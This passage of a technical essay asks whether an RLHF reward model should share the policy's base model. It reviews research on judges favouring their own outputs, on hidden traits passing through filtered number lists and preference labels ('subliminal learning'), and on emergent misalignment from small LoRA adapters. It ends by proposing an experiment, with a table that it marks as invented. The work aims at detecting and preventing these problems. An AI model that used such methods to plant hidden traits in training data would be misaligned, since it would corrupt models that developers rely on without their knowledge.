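Much of the bias seems to come from surface features. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, while a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. A developer therefore can't find this bias by asking the judge. Correcting the judge's scores with a held-out set of examples worked better, cutting GPT-4's excess errors in favour of related models from 17.8 to 7.3 points on pairs that people had already judged.

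The result most relevant to RLHF is also the most reassuring. The score was only 5.2% when the students learned through DPO from the large models' choices between existing responses and never imitated the judge's text. An ordinary reward adapter likewise scores responses without writing text for the policy to copy.

A policy on the judge's base doesn't need to copy the judge's text, because it starts out writing like the base. A bonus that every response receives makes no difference, but the judge can still favour typical responses over unusual ones. Kim and Choi (2026) observed this in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, where a judge and a policy started from the same model. The judge scored text by the log-probability it assigned, and these scores correlated at 0.98 or more with the policy's own log-probabilities. Training shifted probability from the policy's rare outputs to its typical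 ones. The effect would probably be weaker with a reward head, which doesn't score probability directly.

### Hidden traits in unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that appear to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the experiment:

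1. A teacher model, with instructions that it loves cats, continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student, without those instructions, trains on the lists that remain.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

In Cloud and colleagues' tests on open-weight models, the student was a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the same base as the teacher. But the teacher's trait came from a prompt, so the tests did not involve transfer between two adapters.

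Their theoretical explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same initial weights. A simplified version shows why. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the outputs. If the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by δ, its outputs differ by Jδ. A student at the starting point that takes one gradient step towards those outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

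δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever the outputs reveal any of the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. On a different base, the student has a different J, and δ no longer describes a meaningful direction in its weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the first step near the shared starting point, and later steps can drift away.

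The condition is sufficient for that first step but not necessary in practice. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number lists from teachers that shared different parts of the students' history. They counted a run as a clear transfer if the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control. The table gives the share of such runs and, among them, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal. All but the last row use Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

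| Teacher and student | Clear transfer | Median increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Two adapters on one base match the top row because everything except the adapters is identical. A separate base would greatly reduce this kind of transfer in these models but would not rule it out.

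Smaller adapters sometimes transferred a trait more strongly than larger ones. In tests by Nief and colleagues on Qwen2.5 7B, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% without an adapter to 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 22.0% at rank 256. They found no transfer with full fine-tuning and concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. That conclusion is too broad, because Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning on Pythia.

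The wolf preference also depended on the system prompt. It appeared when the student had the same system prompt as in training, but dropped to 12.9% when the researchers removed the prompt. In tests with other animals, switching the adapter off only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt removed most of the effect. A developer who tests an adapter with a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss a trait that users would see.

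### Traits in preference labels and scores

A reward model doesn't write training text for the policy, so the number-list experiments don't show whether a reward model's traits can spread to the policy. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) limited the judge to one choice per prompt. A neutral Qwen2.5 7B student wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the model, acting as judge, calculated how much more probable each list became when its instructions said it loved a certain animal. The list with the largest increase became the preferred response, and the one with the smallest became the rejected one.

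The researchers trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another with the labels reversed. The first student gave the target animal a higher probability than the second did on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 50% would mean no effect. A consistent bias across 30,000 labels can be passed on even though no single pair reveals it.

This design makes transfer easier than it would be in ordinary RLHF, because subtracting the neutral score isolates the trait. When the judge stated its choice between two lists in words, the figures were 0%, 12% and 34%, so the effect went the wrong way. A judge with the preference already trained into its weights did better for lions and pandas but not for cats. Magistrali and colleagues did not test a judge and student with different bases. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) suggests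 that a separate base would not always prevent transfer, since it describes a method of selecting preference pairs whose hidden traits transfer to different student models.

Kim and Choi came closer to RLHF by using the judge's full score as the reward in GRPO. Their students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was the student's own starting model, prompted or fine-tuned to favour one animal. For each run, they also trained a matching student with a judge that favoured a different animal, so that any change common to both runs would cancel when they compared the two.

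For one training step, the change in the student's preference is approximately

η · sum over i of (advantage_i · k_i)

where k_i measures how far making response i more probable also raises the preference for the animal. Suppose two lists have k values of 0.3 and −0.3. A judge whose trait gives them advantages of 1 and −1 shifts the preference by 0.6η, even though neither list mentions an animal. A judge on another base may have an equally strong trait, but if it favours lists with no consistent k, the positive and negative terms cancel.

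The trait transferred in 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge type, text type and animal pair. To check the cause in two of those combinations, the researchers replaced the two judges' scores with their average. The policies moved just as far from their starting point, but the transfer disappeared.

When a judge from the other model family replaced the original one, none of the 46 combinations showed significant transfer. There was also no significant transfer in 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, some of which came from the student's own family. Averaged over all the combinations, transfer was clearly stronger when the student's own model was the judge. Sharing the exact starting weights therefore mattered much more than coming from the same company.

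Kim and Choi also tried judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 updates, six of twelve combinations showed transfer, four toward the judge's preference and two away from it. The students' implied choices moved by at most one percentage point. The animal effects were small too. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animals by about 7% between the paired runs, and there was little reliable evidence that the students' actual answers changed.

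These results are the best evidence for a specific risk in sharing a base model, but they come from small models, short runs and a judge that scored text by its probability. A reward head trained on human preferences might inherit much less of its base model's incidental bias, or a small effect might accumulate over a longer run.

### How much a small adapter can change

An adapter with few weights can change a model's behaviour broadly. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a rank-1 adapter to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data causes broad misbehaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust the phenomenon is, reuses that setup on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The training data are risky financial advice, and a scaling factor of 256 multiplies the adapter's effect.

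A low-rank adapter can still push strongly along its few directions. A rank-1 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only 8,192 weights, but its product AB can alter all 16.8 million entries. If the model uses the affected direction for many kinds of answer, even an adapter this small can change them all.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a case where low-rank adapters caused broader misbehaviour than full fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on 6,000 answers containing insecure code, then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. With low-rank LoRA, 3.4% of responses were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They suggest that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn only the coding habit, while a small adapter more easily produces the habit by using a general "misaligned persona" already in the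 base.

Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 24% misaligned responses, so the result doesn't show that adapters are more dangerous in general. The two methods also used different learning rates, which weren't chosen to make the training equally effective. But Drake and Eberstadt give good reason not to judge an adapter's risk by its size. Training a reward adapter on one narrow kind of preference could similarly shift its scores on other subjects. None of these experiments tested that, but a developer could check by scoring a broad set of labelled pairs before and after training.

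Removing a harmful unmerged adapter restores the base exactly, whereas after full fine-tuning the operator needs a saved copy of the old weights. But removing a faulty reward adapter does not repair the policy, because whatever the policy learned from the faulty scores remains in the policy adapter. The developer has to retrain or discard that adapter as well.

### The case for sharing a base

A reward model built on the policy's base covers the same languages, formats and technical subjects as the policy. With a different base, the reward model may give almost random scores to responses in a language it handles badly. Sharing a base also saves the memory that a second one would need.

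The choice between a more competent judge and a more independent one depends on how many of the policy's errors are inherited from the base. Suppose a judge on the same base detects 80% of ordinary errors but only 20% of inherited ones, while a judge on another base detects 70% of both. The shared-base judge detects more errors overall as long as fewer than one in six is inherited, which may well be true at the start of training. But reinforcement learning removes the errors that the judge detects and leaves or encourages the others, so the inherited share should grow, and the judge on the other base may become the better one.

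This favours using both judges at different times. A developer can train against the adapter on the shared base and have a second judge, built on another base, score a sample of responses at each checkpoint. If the second judge scores 5% of the responses, it adds little computation, and it needs GPU memory only while it runs. The most useful responses to find are those that the training judge scores highly and the second judge scores poorly. People still need to examine these, because the second judge may be the weaker one.

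### An experiment to settle the question

None of the experiments above trained reward adapters on the policy's base and on another base with the same preference data. Doing so with only one policy would leave a problem, because one base may simply make better judges. A fairer test would use two bases, P and Q, of similar size. The researchers would train a reward adapter on each, train a policy on each base against each reward adapter, and ask people to compare the results with that base's original supervised model. These win rates are invented to illustrate the calculation:

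| | Judge on P | Judge on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on P | 60% | 63% |
| Policy on Q | 58% | 57% |

Policies average 60.5% with a judge on the other base and 58.5% with a judge on the same base. Sharing a base therefore lowers the average by 2 percentage points. Each judge and each policy appears once in each average, so differences in their general quality cancel out.

With 5,000 human comparisons for each of the four policies, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.7 points, small enough to detect a 2-point effect. The researchers would also need several training runs per policy, because the results of reinforcement learning vary between runs. They should compare the policies at several KL divergences, since the harm from a shared error may appear only after long training.

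Smaller tests within the same experiment could separate the causes. Questions with known answers would show whether a judge approves the wrong answers that its own base tends to give. The researchers could also have a third model rewrite the responses, as Li, Sun and colleagues did, to see how much of a judge's preference depends on familiar style. To look for hidden traits, they could give one reward adapter an irrelevant preference and remove every visible sign of it from the responses. They would then test whether the preference reaches the policy on the same base more often than the policy on the other base.
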